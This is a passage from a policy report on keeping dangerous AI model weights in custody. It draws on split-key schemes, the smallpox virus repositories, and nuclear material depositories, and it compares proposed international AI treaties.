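The change weakened the original protection, since two trustees can now collude. Readers of Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) noticed this, and one proposed five trustees with a threshold of three. That would have tolerated two lost keys and still stopped any two trustees from acting alone. It would have required recruiting two more trustees, which seems a small burden for an election and a very small one for a dangerous model.

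Outsiders could at least see what had gone wrong, because the election's public page on Helios showed that two trustees had uploaded their contributions and one had not. A custodian of weights could similarly publish how many holders had proved in its yearly checks that they still had their shares. It might be wiser not to name the holders who had failed, since this would help a thief choose whom to target.

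The episode embarrassed IACR and set it back a month, but it could hold a second vote. If a custodian loses the key to a unique model, the only remedy is to train something similar from scratch. The trustees also had to keep their keys for only a few weeks, much less time than some of the holds that AI developers may require.

### Copies outside custody

Splitting a key protects only the file it encrypts. A developer that has used a model internally may have copies on hundreds of processors, in backups and on a cloud provider's machines. It may also have earlier versions saved during training that are almost as capable. If the developer overlooks one unencrypted copy with a 5 per cent yearly chance of theft, the total yearly risk under a 3-of-5 threshold is about 5.1 per cent, almost all of it from that copy.

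If the developer hides a copy, the key holders will not notice, because their shares and the encrypted file will be intact.

Finding hidden copies therefore requires insiders who report them, and inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claims about AI. An engineer who knows of a second copy needs someone outside the company to tell, and protection from being fired for reporting it. Inspectors can also look for a copy that is running, since running the model takes many expensive chips. This is easier when they know where all the chips are. If the developer can rent other chips abroad, inspectors may look in the wrong place.

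Custody is easiest to arrange early. A company that encrypts a model on the day training ends has only a few copies to account for. After six months of internal use, it may have thousands, and perhaps no employee knows where they all are.

### Joint approval in hardware

The second limit arises when the holders decrypt the artifact. Once three of them combine their shares, the whole key exists on one computer, and whoever controls that computer can instantly copy its 32 bytes. Anyone with a copy can from then on decrypt the artifact without the other holders. Helios partly avoids this, because each trustee uses their own key to calculate a contribution to the result and nobody assembles a complete key. But the process still produces a decrypted result, which is the purpose of an election but, for a dangerous model, means that usable weights are on somebody's machine.

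ICANN solves the problem by never letting its key leave the security module in readable form. The rules also limit what the module may sign, so the three officers cannot lawfully use the key for anything else. An AI model is much harder to confine. A signing key takes up a few hundred bytes and is used for a handful of calculations every quarter. The protected area for a trillion-parameter model has to include at least 25 processors and the connections between them.

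Model locking, in which chips keep the weights encrypted and run them only with outside approval, would extend this kind of protection to a whole model. Combined with a divided key, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The holders agree on a program that may use the weights, such as a fixed set of safety tests, and record its hash.
2. The protected processors load the program, calculate its hash and sign the result with a private key that the manufacturer has built into them.
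3. Each holder checks the signature and the hash, then sends a share of the key through an encrypted connection that ends inside the processors.
4. Once enough shares arrive, the processors rebuild the key, decrypt the weights in protected memory and run the program.
5. They send out the test results and erase the key and the weights. Another run requires new approval.

No person sees the whole key, and the owner of the machines cannot use the model for other work. This would meet the third test, no use by the holder, better than any contract could. It would also let an authority learn about the model during custody. The holders still have to read the program carefully, because approving one that lets staff ask the model anything amounts to approving every use.

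Parts of this already exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* describes secure enclaves on Nvidia's AI processors that could run only code both sides have approved. Anthropic's enclave trial with OpenMined and the British government's AI institute used the same principle.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warned in November 2024 that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced governments. The private key built into each chip is an obvious target. A thief who extracts it from one chip can make an ordinary computer pass for a protected one, and the holders would then send their key shares to the thief.

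The same report describes a sturdier design, in which a secure processor sits beside each AI chip and controls what it does. An enclosure around them destroys the chip if it detects tampering. One version could probably be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing chips, so it might have been ready by now if someone had started at once. But the 2026 survey by Gekker and colleagues still listed tamper-resistant hardware for weights as work to be done. The experts surveyed did not rank it among the six most cost-effective priorities, perhaps because they expect it to be slow or expensive. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which favours model locking, also acknowledged in September 2025 that some of its proposed mechanisms, particularly those that modify hardware, were not ready to deploy.

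A custodian in 2026 can confidently split a key among several holders, but should not rely on hardware alone once the model is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* suggests that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. The holders could travel to an isolated site, enter their shares of the key, watch the tests, and see the staff destroy the drives afterwards.

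ICANN requires enough officers to stay in the room while its module is active, and a custodian could adopt the same rule. If three of five holders had to be present around the clock, each would be on duty for more than 14 hours a day on average. Tests longer than a few days would need more holders, or the staff would have to erase the decrypted weights every evening and start again in the morning.

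## Two national repositories under international inspection: smallpox virus

Two government laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, store the last known samples of smallpox virus. The two governments have been the only authorised holders since the mid-1980s, while the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) have argued about whether to destroy the virus. Either government could open its stock without the other's help. WHO tries to restrain both governments with rules on research and inspectors who visit each laboratory roughly every two years.

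### From more than 70 laboratories to two

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). In the mid-1970s, more than 70 laboratories had samples of variola, the virus that causes the disease. A vaccination campaign ended natural infections in 1977, leaving laboratories as the only known source of a new epidemic. Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox in August 1978, almost certainly from that laboratory, and died the next month.

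WHO could not seize the samples, so it asked laboratories to destroy them or, according to Forbes' *Will Destruction Of Smallpox Virus Get Postponed Again?*, send them to two central repositories. WHO formally recommended this in 1981, as Joklik recalls in *The Remaining Smallpox Virus Stocks Are Too Valuable To Be Destroyed*, and exempted only the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow. Britain sent its samples to Atlanta, and South Africa destroyed its own in 1983. In 1994 the Russian collection moved from Moscow to VECTOR, a virology centre near Novosibirsk in Siberia that had worked on Soviet biological weapons.

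A country that gave up the virus could still keep parts of it. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), South Africa kept cloned pieces of variola DNA until January 2014, when staff destroyed them in front of WHO biosafety personnel, a member of WHO's smallpox committee and other witnesses. The witnesses could confirm that the tubes they saw were destroyed, but nobody could prove that no others existed.

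### Permission, DNA limits and inspection

Experiments with live variola virus require WHO's permission and must take place in the high-containment laboratory of one of the two repositories. The Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research, which WHO convened in 1999, assesses the proposals, and WHO staff approve them, as they did for ten in 2018. The committee has members from every WHO region and also oversees the inspections, the sequencing of samples and the distribution of viral DNA, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

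Laboratories outside the two repositories may work with fragments of the DNA, but none may hold more than 20 per cent of the genome, or about 37,000 of its roughly 186,000 letters. The Scientist's *7 recommendations on smallpox* described this limit when it was still a proposal that WHO had not approved. The limit applies to each laboratory separately, so five laboratories with different fragments could hold the whole genome between them. WHO also forbids anyone to modify variola genetically or try to make live virus from DNA.

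These rules are unusually strict on the third test, no use by the holder, since no AI developer has to ask an outsider before each use of a dangerous model. Their legal basis is weaker. WHO intends countries to write its DNA rules into their own laws or guidelines. According to *Trump's W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025), a New York Times article reposted by Talk With Rattan, WHO's role in approving research is officially advisory, though in practice it can refuse permission. A government that ignored a refusal would face embarrassment and suspicion, but no penalty.

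The inspections are based on a 2007 resolution of the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states. Independent experts inspect each repository every two years. They usually visit after staff have shut down and decontaminated the laboratory for maintenance, because they can then enter rooms that are hard to reach during normal work. According to WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*, the reports become public after WHO removes sensitive details. In the 2019 round, one international team inspected both laboratories against the same standard, which covered 16 aspects of laboratory safety and security.

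The inspectors grade each problem by severity, and the most serious problems call for immediate correction. WHO found no new problem of that kind on its 2017 visit to Atlanta, but it gave the CDC 30 days to produce an action plan for lesser ones. It also stated that the CDC remained responsible for the virus. WHO therefore acts as an inspector and licensing body, while the two governments have custody of the virus.

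### Thirty years of postponement

In 1996 the Assembly agreed to destroy the remaining virus on 30 June 1999, subject to a final decision that it has never taken.

| Year | What the Assembly did |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Set 30 June 1999 as the date for destruction |
| 1999 | Allowed retention until 2002 at the latest, for research |
| 2002 | Allowed further "temporary" retention, with no new date |
| 2007 | Asked for a major review of the research in 2010 |
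| 2011 | Reaffirmed that the virus should be destroyed, and put off discussion of a date to 2014 |
| 2014 | Set no date; WHO turned to experts on synthetic biology |
| 2016 | Put the question off to 2019 |
| 2019 | Set no date |
| 2024 | Endorsed continued retention, with a review in 2029 or sooner |

The 2002 resolution changed the arrangement most. Until then, the virus had a destruction date, though the Assembly could move it. The new resolution, reproduced in the National Library of Medicine's *Success*, required research to be "outcome-oriented and time-limited" but postponed setting a date until members reached consensus on one. The United States and Russia are both members, so either could block a consensus, and without one the virus stayed where it was.

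In 2011 the United States argued that the world still needed better vaccines and drugs, and 27 countries supported it. Iran led the opposition, which only seven countries backed, according to CPHI Online's *WHO Meeting Decides to Delay Smallpox Demolition*. The Assembly last considered destruction in 2024. Smallpox had no separate item on the agenda for its May 2026 session, which the People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, has published.

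Each time, the research programme gave members a new reason to wait. In 1999 they wanted safer vaccines, antiviral drugs and better diagnostic tests. In 2002 the programme was still unfinished. In a 2012 speech, *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)*, the People's Health Movement complained that the major review had implied the research was nearly over, yet the number and scope of projects were growing. All the live-virus proposals that WHO reported approving for 2013–2014 extended existing projects, which could mean that the programme was winding down or that projects rarely ended.

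The goal for drug research shifted over time. In July 2018, the US regulator approved tecovirimat, the first drug for smallpox. That September, most of the committee's members thought vaccine developers needed no live virus beyond the studies WHO had already approved, and members disagreed about whether developing diagnostic tests required it. Most did still want live virus for drug research, partly because they thought it prudent to have a second drug that worked differently. The US regulator approved such a drug, brincidofovir, in 2021, but in November 2024 the committee again recommended that both repositories keep developing drugs.

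By then mpox, a related and usually much milder disease, had spread worldwide and provided a newer reason for the research. WHO's *Progress reports* counts 124,753 confirmed cases and 272 deaths in 128 countries from 2022 to 2024. In rare cases, resistance to tecovirimat had developed in patients who needed long treatment. Member states also noted that smallpox research had helped in the mpox emergencies. These are respectable reasons for research, but they gave the programme a purpose with no obvious end, when it was supposed to make the virus unnecessary.

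Repeated short extensions also make the risk easy to underestimate. Suppose the virus has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of escaping from each repository. A three-year extension adds a risk of about 0.6 per cent, which may look acceptable beside a promising new drug. Over the 27 years since the first deadline, the risk comes to more than 5 per cent. An authority that extends custody should therefore compare the total risk with everything the research has achieved, as well as comparing the risk and benefits of the next few years.

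### Arguments for destruction and retention

Those who favour destruction point out that it would prevent the remaining virus from being stolen or accidentally released. The Scientist's *Time to Destroy Remaining Smallpox Virus?* presents the case of Gareth Williams, who conceded that an escape was unlikely but still wanted the virus destroyed. Most people now have no immunity, because countries stopped routine vaccination decades ago. Manufacturers don't need variola to make the vaccine, which uses a related virus, vaccinia. Scientists also have variola's full genetic sequence, and Asher reports that a 2010 review for WHO found no essential public health purpose for the live stocks.

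Gronvall and Sell make a different argument in The Scientist's *Destroy All Samples of the Smallpox Virus*. They accept that the Atlanta samples are secure and inaccessible, but think that keeping them harms American security by making disinformation more believable. They wrote after rumours had blamed laboratories in Ukraine for the international mpox outbreak.

The researchers who want to keep the virus reply that their work is unfinished. Grant reported in *Researchers* in 2014 that three scientists led by the CDC's Inger Damon had urged the Assembly to wait. Humans are variola's only natural host, so experiments with related viruses in animals may be a poor guide to smallpox in people. Scientists also want to know how the virus evolved and how it evades the immune system. Other countries may have secretly kept samples. An American intelligence assessment cited in Talk With Rattan's article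 concluded that Russia probably hides some for military use. Destroying the official stocks would not eliminate any secret ones, and defenders would no longer have the virus for testing their drugs.

The main dispute is over how useful the live virus is. There are no smallpox patients to take part in a trial, so the US regulator approved tecovirimat largely on evidence from monkeys and rabbits infected with related viruses. This suggests that researchers can develop a drug without much variola, but they still want to confirm that it stops variola itself, especially if resistance emerges. WHO's research programme for 2020–2023 included testing 15 compounds on live variola after they had worked well against related viruses.

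In the 1990s Lev Sandakhchiev, who ran VECTOR, made a political case for keeping the virus. His paper *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks* traced the pressure for destruction to mutual suspicion during the Cold War and argued that Russia was no longer a military threat. That argument is much less convincing now. Sandakhchiev and Damon both worked for the institutions that held the virus. They knew more about it than almost anyone, but their laboratories stood to lose a research programme if the stocks were destroyed.

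### Inspections after the American withdrawal

WHO's inspectors visited VECTOR from 3 to 8 November 2025 and the CDC from 27 April to 1 May 2026. At the CDC, WHO (2026) found that the laboratory still met international standards and that no problem required immediate correction. It identified areas for improvement and asked for an action plan, much as it had in 2017.

The second visit came three months after the United States announced that it had left WHO. President Trump had given notice in January 2025, and a week later his administration ordered the CDC to stop working with the organisation. On 22 January 2026, the government said in CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) that it would deal with WHO only in a limited way, to complete the withdrawal. An inspection of the country's smallpox laboratory hardly fits that description, yet it took place almost exactly on the schedule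 WHO had set before the withdrawal took effect.

WHO's members have not accepted that the United States has left. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave after a year's notice if it had paid its dues, and it still owes about $280 million. WHO's board avoided the question in February. AFP's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026) reports that only Israel commented on the American departure. In May a committee of the Assembly agreed to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 unless the country pays. Gian Luca Burci, WHO's former legal counsel, told Health Policy Watch that WHO still considers the country a member (*World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*, 2026). The inspectors could therefore treat the visit as routine, while the Americans could regard it as voluntary.

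The visit shows that inspection depends more on the host country's consent than on its membership of WHO. Even a member could refuse, since WHO cannot force a country to admit inspectors. The United States had good reasons to let them in, because a refusal would have encouraged rumours that it was developing a weapon and given Russia an excuse to refuse too. David Evans, a Canadian virologist who has twice inspected the CDC's laboratory, thought leaving WHO might not make a leak more likely, but he valued the cooperation because "it keeps people talking to each other."

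Leaving WHO has drawbacks, though. In a letter that the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) published in March, 20 senators complained that the United States had lost its voice in decisions about both stockpiles. CDC staff used to join inspections in Russia, and the senators asked whether they still could. Thomas Frieden, a former CDC director, had warned the previous year that Americans needed to be in WHO to inspect the Russian laboratory. One successful visit is also weak evidence that the next, due in 2028, will succeed, because the government may be less willing by then and WHO may have less money. The American departure has already contributed to the loss of nearly a quarter of WHO's staff.

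Inspection was irregular even before the withdrawal. Inspectors are supposed to come every two years, but WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* list no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, a gap of four years and eight months. The pandemic probably explains much of this gap, since the schedule depends on inspectors being able to travel. The longest gap in Atlanta was a little over three years.

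### Forgotten vials, accidents and ownership

In the summer of 2014, a researcher clearing a US Food and Drug Administration storage room in Maryland found 16 vials that were labeled variola or might contain the virus. The Scientist's *Smallpox Vials Found in FDA Storage* dates them to the 1950s. The room was on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had no authority to hold the virus. Staff sent the vials to the CDC, where tests found live virus in six. The samples belonged to four strains, one of them previously unknown. After sequencing the virus, the CDC destroyed all the vials in front of WHO witnesses.

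For three decades, officials had said that only Atlanta and the Russian repository had the virus, so inspectors had no reason to look anywhere else. Grens's *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems* reports that Congress, the CDC and the FBI investigated the discovery, and that an NIH panel examined how staff had overlooked the vials. Nobody seems to have hidden the vials, which were still there after the people who knew what they were had gone. Once the authorities had them, they handled them well and destroyed them without a long debate like the Assembly's, presumably because no research programme depended on them.

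The authorised repositories have had accidents too. In April 2021, one of the CDC's long-term freezers failed. Staff moved its samples to a spare freezer, repaired the first and moved the samples back on 2 August. They informed WHO in writing, according to a committee report copied in *One of the CDC's repository freezers for variola virus smallpox collection*, a forum post. The spare freezer prevented a loss, but moving frozen virus creates an opportunity for a mistake or a theft, so reliable equipment helps prevent leaks as well as losses.

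At VECTOR, a gas cylinder exploded during renovation work on 16 September 2019, breaking windows and starting a fire that burned a worker. Russian officials said that the room contained no dangerous biological material and that the public was safe. They may well have been right, since as far as anyone outside knows, the accident did not involve the smallpox laboratory. But WHO's inspectors had visited seven months before, and their next listed visit came four years later, so outsiders had to rely on the custodian's own account, just as they relied on Anthropic and OpenAI after the incidents of October 2026. An inspection agreement could require a special visit within days of any serious accident.

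It is also unsettled who owns the samples. When laboratories sent their strains to the repositories, the urgent task was to get the virus out of poorly protected buildings, and legal title seemed minor. In 2007 the Assembly asked WHO to look into who owned the strains. A country that sent samples to Atlanta might argue that it had only deposited them and could demand their return, while the United States might say they were a gift. Under the Roman rules, the sender's right to object depends on which of them is correct. A custodian of an AI model should settle ownership on the day of deposit, while everyone involved still wants to agree.

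### Synthesis of horsepox

Destroying every sample would no longer guarantee that smallpox virus was gone. In 2016 the advisory committee learned that scientists had built horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA they had ordered from a company. Evans, the inspector who had praised cooperation with WHO, led the work at the University of Alberta, and his team published its method in January 2018. Horsepox DNA is about 212,000 letters long, longer than the DNA of smallpox virus, so length alone would not prevent someone from building smallpox virus the same way.

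An expert group had already warned WHO in 2015 that synthetic biology had increased the risk that smallpox would return. The 2016 World Health Assembly heard that someone could create the virus using public information and common laboratory procedures. This possibility weakens the case for destroying the last samples. It also weakens the case for keeping them, since a country that had destroyed its stock could remake the virus in an emergency. The same reasoning applies to an AI finding that a rival may rediscover.

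People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication* calls this ironic, arguing that nobody could synthesise the virus if governments had destroyed it in 1996, on the mistaken premise that nobody had sequenced it by then. American and Russian scientists had published complete sequences by the mid-1990s, partly to preserve a scientific record of the virus after its destruction. Destroying the virus is now less useful because those sequences can be used to synthesise it.

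Still, thawing a vial is far easier than assembling a virus. Someone who wanted to make variola would need skilled virologists and would have to get the DNA past suppliers that screen orders. For a small group without those skills, the frozen samples are the easier way to get the virus. Destroying the samples would do much less to stop a hostile state than to stop such a group.

### Rinderpest

Rinderpest, a viral disease that killed huge numbers of cattle, is the only disease besides smallpox that people have eradicated. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Organisation for Animal Health declared the world free of the disease in 2011, when dozens of laboratories still had samples of the virus. The two organisations asked countries to destroy the samples or move them to facilities they had approved. They also required researchers to get permission before working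 with the virus, and have kept pressing the remaining holders to destroy their samples.

The Pirbright Institute in England had one of the largest collections of rinderpest virus. Its scientists sequenced the samples, then destroyed more than 3,000 vials in June 2019. They reasoned that the sequences preserved what researchers would want to know, and that a laboratory could recreate the virus from them if necessary. Recreating rinderpest is easier than recreating smallpox because its genome has only about 16,000 letters. Destroying the vials removed the risk that someone would drop or steal one, but a skilled laboratory could still use the sequences to make the virus.

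Destruction of rinderpest stocks has progressed faster than that of smallpox, partly because it does not depend on a single vote. Each laboratory that destroys its virus reduces the risk, even while others are deciding, and laboratories that want to keep it need approval. Opponents of the smallpox stocks have to persuade the whole Assembly, including the two governments that hold them. Rinderpest was also an easier case because it does not infect people and few governments would regard a cattle virus as essential to national defence.

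### From frozen virus to model weights

Requiring outside permission for each experiment would work at least as well for AI models as it does for smallpox virus. WHO has to trust that scientists at VECTOR keep to an approved plan for the two years between visits. A custodian of weights could record every question staff ask the model and let inspectors read the log the same day. Smallpox inspectors can best examine pipes and air filters when the laboratory is empty and decontaminated, but AI inspectors would want to visit while the model is running, because they can't tell from a switched-off model who has been using it.

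The researcher who found the Maryland vials could report them, and the CDC had the authority and equipment to take them. The case also suggests that engineers who report a stray copy of a dangerous model need both protection from their employer and an outside body that is ready to take charge of the copy and have it erased in front of witnesses.

The 20 per cent limit is harder to apply to AI models. A fragment of viral DNA helps a scientist develop a diagnostic test, but a fifth of a model's weights has little use in most research. Dividing the key protects the whole file better, and researchers can still test the complete model under supervision.

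There is also no equivalent of the smallpox vaccine to protect the world's computers from a stolen AI model, although fixing the flaws it could exploit would help. In 2019 WHO had 2.8 million doses of smallpox vaccine in Switzerland and pledges of another 27 million, and countries had an estimated 600 to 700 million altogether. These might not be enough, and CIDRAP's *National Academies report says US not ready for intentional, accidental smallpox outbreak* describes experts' doubts that the United States could organise enough tests, vaccines and treatments. But the doses give health workers a way to contain an outbreak after custody fails.

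Smallpox virus is at least as dangerous now as it was in 1996, because fewer people are immune, so the Assembly still faces much the same choice after nearly three decades of delay. An AI model, by contrast, would probably fall behind its rivals before a single three-year postponement ended.

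## International depositories: nuclear material and proposals for AI

WHO inspects the two smallpox repositories, but the American and Russian governments hold the virus. In an international depository, an international body would hold the dangerous item itself, and perhaps own it. A government that wanted the item would have to apply under rules agreed by the member states. Governments have considered such arrangements for nuclear material since 1946. They have built one, for a kind of uranium that countries with nuclear power stations can normally buy.

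### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, would stop making them and dispose of its stock once the system was working.

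Baruch drew on a report that a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had written that spring. The committee did not trust inspection alone, because an inspector at a national uranium plant has to work out what the government intends to do with the product, and governments change their minds. If only the authority could lawfully run such a plant, any other plant would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The same reasoning supports a depository for AI models. If only the depository may hold a dangerous model, an inspector who finds a copy elsewhere has found a violation and does not have to establish how the developer uses it.

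The plan failed largely because each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch wanted international control in place before the United States gave up its bombs. Five days after he presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons and destroying them within three months, with controls to follow. Baruch also wanted to prevent countries from using their Security Council vetoes to block the punishment of violators, but the Soviet Union refused. It was also building its own bomb and did not want foreigners managing its nuclear industry. The commission approved the plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but no agreement followed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

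### Eisenhower's bank and the IAEA Statute

On 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a smaller plan to the UN General Assembly, under which governments would contribute some of their uranium and fissile material, which can sustain a chain reaction, to an international agency. The agency would guard the material and provide it for peaceful uses. Eisenhower thought scientists could make this store "essentially immune to surprise seizure". No country would have to disarm, but each contribution would leave less material for bombs.

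Soviet leaders objected that a country could contribute a little material and go on making weapons with the rest, and at first they wanted a ban on using nuclear weapons. Negotiations took years, and by the time the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, uranium was easier to find and the United States was supplying other countries directly. The United States offered the agency 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, while the Soviet Union offered 50 and Britain 20. The agency became a broker and, above all, an inspector. In its first supply deal, it arranged for Canadian uranium to go to Japan without storing any itself.

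The IAEA's Statute still contains the idea of a bank. Where the agency applies safeguards under the Statute, Article XII.A.5 lets it require a country to deposit plutonium and other fissile by-products beyond what the country needs for specified peaceful uses. The agency must return the material promptly when the country requests it for such a use. Article IX requires the agency to protect its stores against forcible seizure and to avoid keeping large amounts in any one country or region. The agency has never used its power to require deposits.

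### The talks on plutonium storage

From 1978 to 1982, an IAEA group of experts tried to turn Article XII.A.5 into a working system. Several countries were separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, expecting to need it in new kinds of reactor. A few kilograms of plutonium are enough for a bomb. Under the proposed system, owners would place their surplus in stores under IAEA control and withdraw it when they had a use for it. Many of the stores would be at the plants that had separated the plutonium.

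The experts could not agree on how much plutonium counted as surplus, what an owner had to prove before withdrawing it, or whether the agency could check what happened to it afterwards. Countries that planned to use a lot of plutonium wanted withdrawals to be nearly automatic. Others thought a store with automatic withdrawals would do little good. Some developing countries suspected that the plan was a new restriction aimed mainly at them. The group's final report set out rival versions of the release rules, and governments adopted none of them. In 1997, nine countries again settled for disclosure instead of custody and agreed to publish yearly figures for their civil plutonium.

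Any depository will find it hard to set the terms for returning what it holds. If depositors can get an item back on request, they give up little and nobody else gains much security, but without that right they may never deposit it.

### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, pledged $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett towards an IAEA bank if governments contributed another $100 million. The United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan did so. The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, but it did not open until 2019.

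The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns a bank of about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fuel one large reactor. The uranium would need much more enrichment to be usable in a bomb. Under a host-state agreement of August 2015, the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan stores it in 60 steel cylinders, and Kazakhstan is responsible for its safety and security. The IAEA also had to negotiate transit agreements with Russia and China because Kazakhstan has no ocean port.

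A country can buy from the bank if it meets three conditions:

1. Exceptional circumstances have disrupted its supply, and it cannot get fuel on the market, from another government or in any other way.
2. The IAEA has found no diversion of its declared nuclear material, and the board is not considering any problem with its safeguards.
3. It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force that covers the uranium.

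The IAEA's director general applies these conditions, and the buyer pays the market price so that the agency can replace the stock. There is no public record of a country drawing on the bank, so its release procedure has not had a real test. The lack of use may mean that the bank reassures governments as intended, or that the market works well enough without it.

The bank succeeded where earlier plans failed partly because no country had to give anything up. The IAEA used donors' money to buy the uranium from ordinary suppliers. Some developing countries still worried that the bank would become an excuse to deny them their own enrichment plants, and the board had to make clear that using it did not mean giving up the right to build them. The bank took 13 years to go from the first pledge to a full store. If a depository for AI models took as long, the first model it was meant to hold would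 be obsolete before it opened.

Russia set up a similar reserve more quickly by keeping ownership of the uranium. Under a March 2010 agreement, it holds 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk in Siberia and has promised to release it when the IAEA asks. This costs the agency very little, but the agency depends on Russia to keep its promise.

### Iran's uranium

Countries can also leave dangerous material with a third country. In May 2010, Iran agreed with Turkey and Brazil to deposit 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium in Turkey while it waited for fuel for a research reactor. The uranium would remain Iran's property, Iran and the IAEA could post observers, and Turkey would return the uranium if the other side broke the terms. Much of this arrangement resembled deposit under Roman law. But Iran had by then made far more uranium and had begun enriching some of it further, so a deposit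 of 1,200 kilograms no longer reassured the United States and its partners. They rejected the arrangement, and the Security Council imposed new sanctions the following month.

Iran did transfer uranium to Russia in 2015. It had agreed that July to cut its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, and on 28 December a ship left for Russia with more than 11 tonnes. Iran received natural uranium in exchange, and sanctions relief followed in January 2016. Russia could keep, use or sell the material, so nobody had to agree on a date for its return. That made the transfer much easier to arrange than a deposit, and it succeeded in removing the uranium from Iran.

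Iran kept centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and people who knew how to build more. The United States left the agreement in May 2018. Iran passed the 300-kilogram limit in July 2019, three and a half years after the shipment, and by mid-2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. A developer that handed over only a model's weights could likewise train a replacement, probably within months.

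### What the AI proposals would do with existing models

Several proposals for international control of AI draw on this nuclear history. Most focus on monitoring chips and training, because chips are physical objects from a few suppliers and the largest training runs need enormous data centres. They cover models that already exist in much less detail.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards, monitor compliance and help share the benefits of AI, but would not store models. Belfield also proposes a joint project, which comes closer to custody. The United States, its allies and leading companies would train the most advanced models together, after which "the model weights could be securely transferred to licensed entities in each participating country". The agency could oversee the transfer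 and watch for copying or dangerous retraining.

Belfield compares this to a central enrichment plant that ships fuel to power stations. But a reactor uses up its fuel, whereas a licensed company could run the same weights indefinitely, and each transfer would create another copy to protect. Existing developers would join the project gradually, mainly because it would get the newest chips first. Belfield sets no terms for models they had already trained.

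The most detailed draft is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. For an approved run, a government would have to give an international technical body, on request, checkpoints of the model (saved copies of its weights), "including the final trained model".

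This clause could place weights in international custody, but its purpose is to let the body monitor training. The draft has no rules on how long the body may keep a copy, when it must erase the copy or who could order its release. Inspectors are not allowed to take data from the training site, so the body might examine the copies there. Scher and colleagues leave the details to an annex that negotiators would have to write.

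Their draft is fairly permissive about older models. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more computing than it would allow. Many had published the weights, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could stop people from using them. Owners could keep running these models but could not use more than 10^23 operations to train them further. The agreement was meant to start before anyone had built a model that was catastrophically dangerous just to run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would require more invasive controls on its use. The unreleased models that Mills described may already be that dangerous.

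Two other clauses could conflict if the technical body became a depository. One requires it to give the United States and China everything it learns that is relevant to compliance, without filtering. The other bars governments from accessing models they did not train unless the owner agrees. A saved copy of a model is arguably information relevant to compliance, so the treaty would need to explicitly exclude model weights from the first clause.

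The draft also touches on recipes, and would require each country to "establish secure infrastructure for reporting and containment of inadvertent discoveries" in restricted areas of AI research. Countries would keep custody of the discoveries and share the reports with an international division. The requirement would cover a much cheaper way to train a powerful model, but apparently not an attack on encryption. The reports would need to leave out the method, or sharing them would spread it.

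*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a nearly identical clause on saved copies. The copies would go to an agency under a council of 15 countries, and the agency would disclose information about declared training runs only if it found a violation. This disclosure rule is better for a depository because the two governments best able to exploit a model would not automatically receive reports about it.

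The Oxford paper *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead that middle-sized economies build their own advanced models so that they do not depend on the United States or China. The founding members would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. The blueprint has no terms for taking in models built by non-members. Abecassis and colleagues expect members' differing interests to make "blanket withholding harder to sustain", which they see as an advantage but which is also a warning for custodians that need to withhold a model.

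In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) report other proposals that would give a joint international laboratory the sole right to develop models above a certain size. One would set the limit at 10^23 operations and another at 10^24. Such a laboratory would hold the weights of the models it trained, but it would also have a developer's usual reasons to use them.

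| Proposal | Who would keep the weights | Terms for models that already exist |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield's agency | Developers | None |
| Belfield's joint project | The project and licensed bodies in member countries | None |
| Scher and colleagues | Developers, with saved copies to a technical body on request | Owners may run them, with a limit on further training |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* | Developers, with saved copies to an international agency on request | A limit on further training |
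| Abecassis and colleagues | The project, unless members license or publish them | None |
| Joint laboratories in Scholefield and colleagues' review | The laboratory | No system of deposit |

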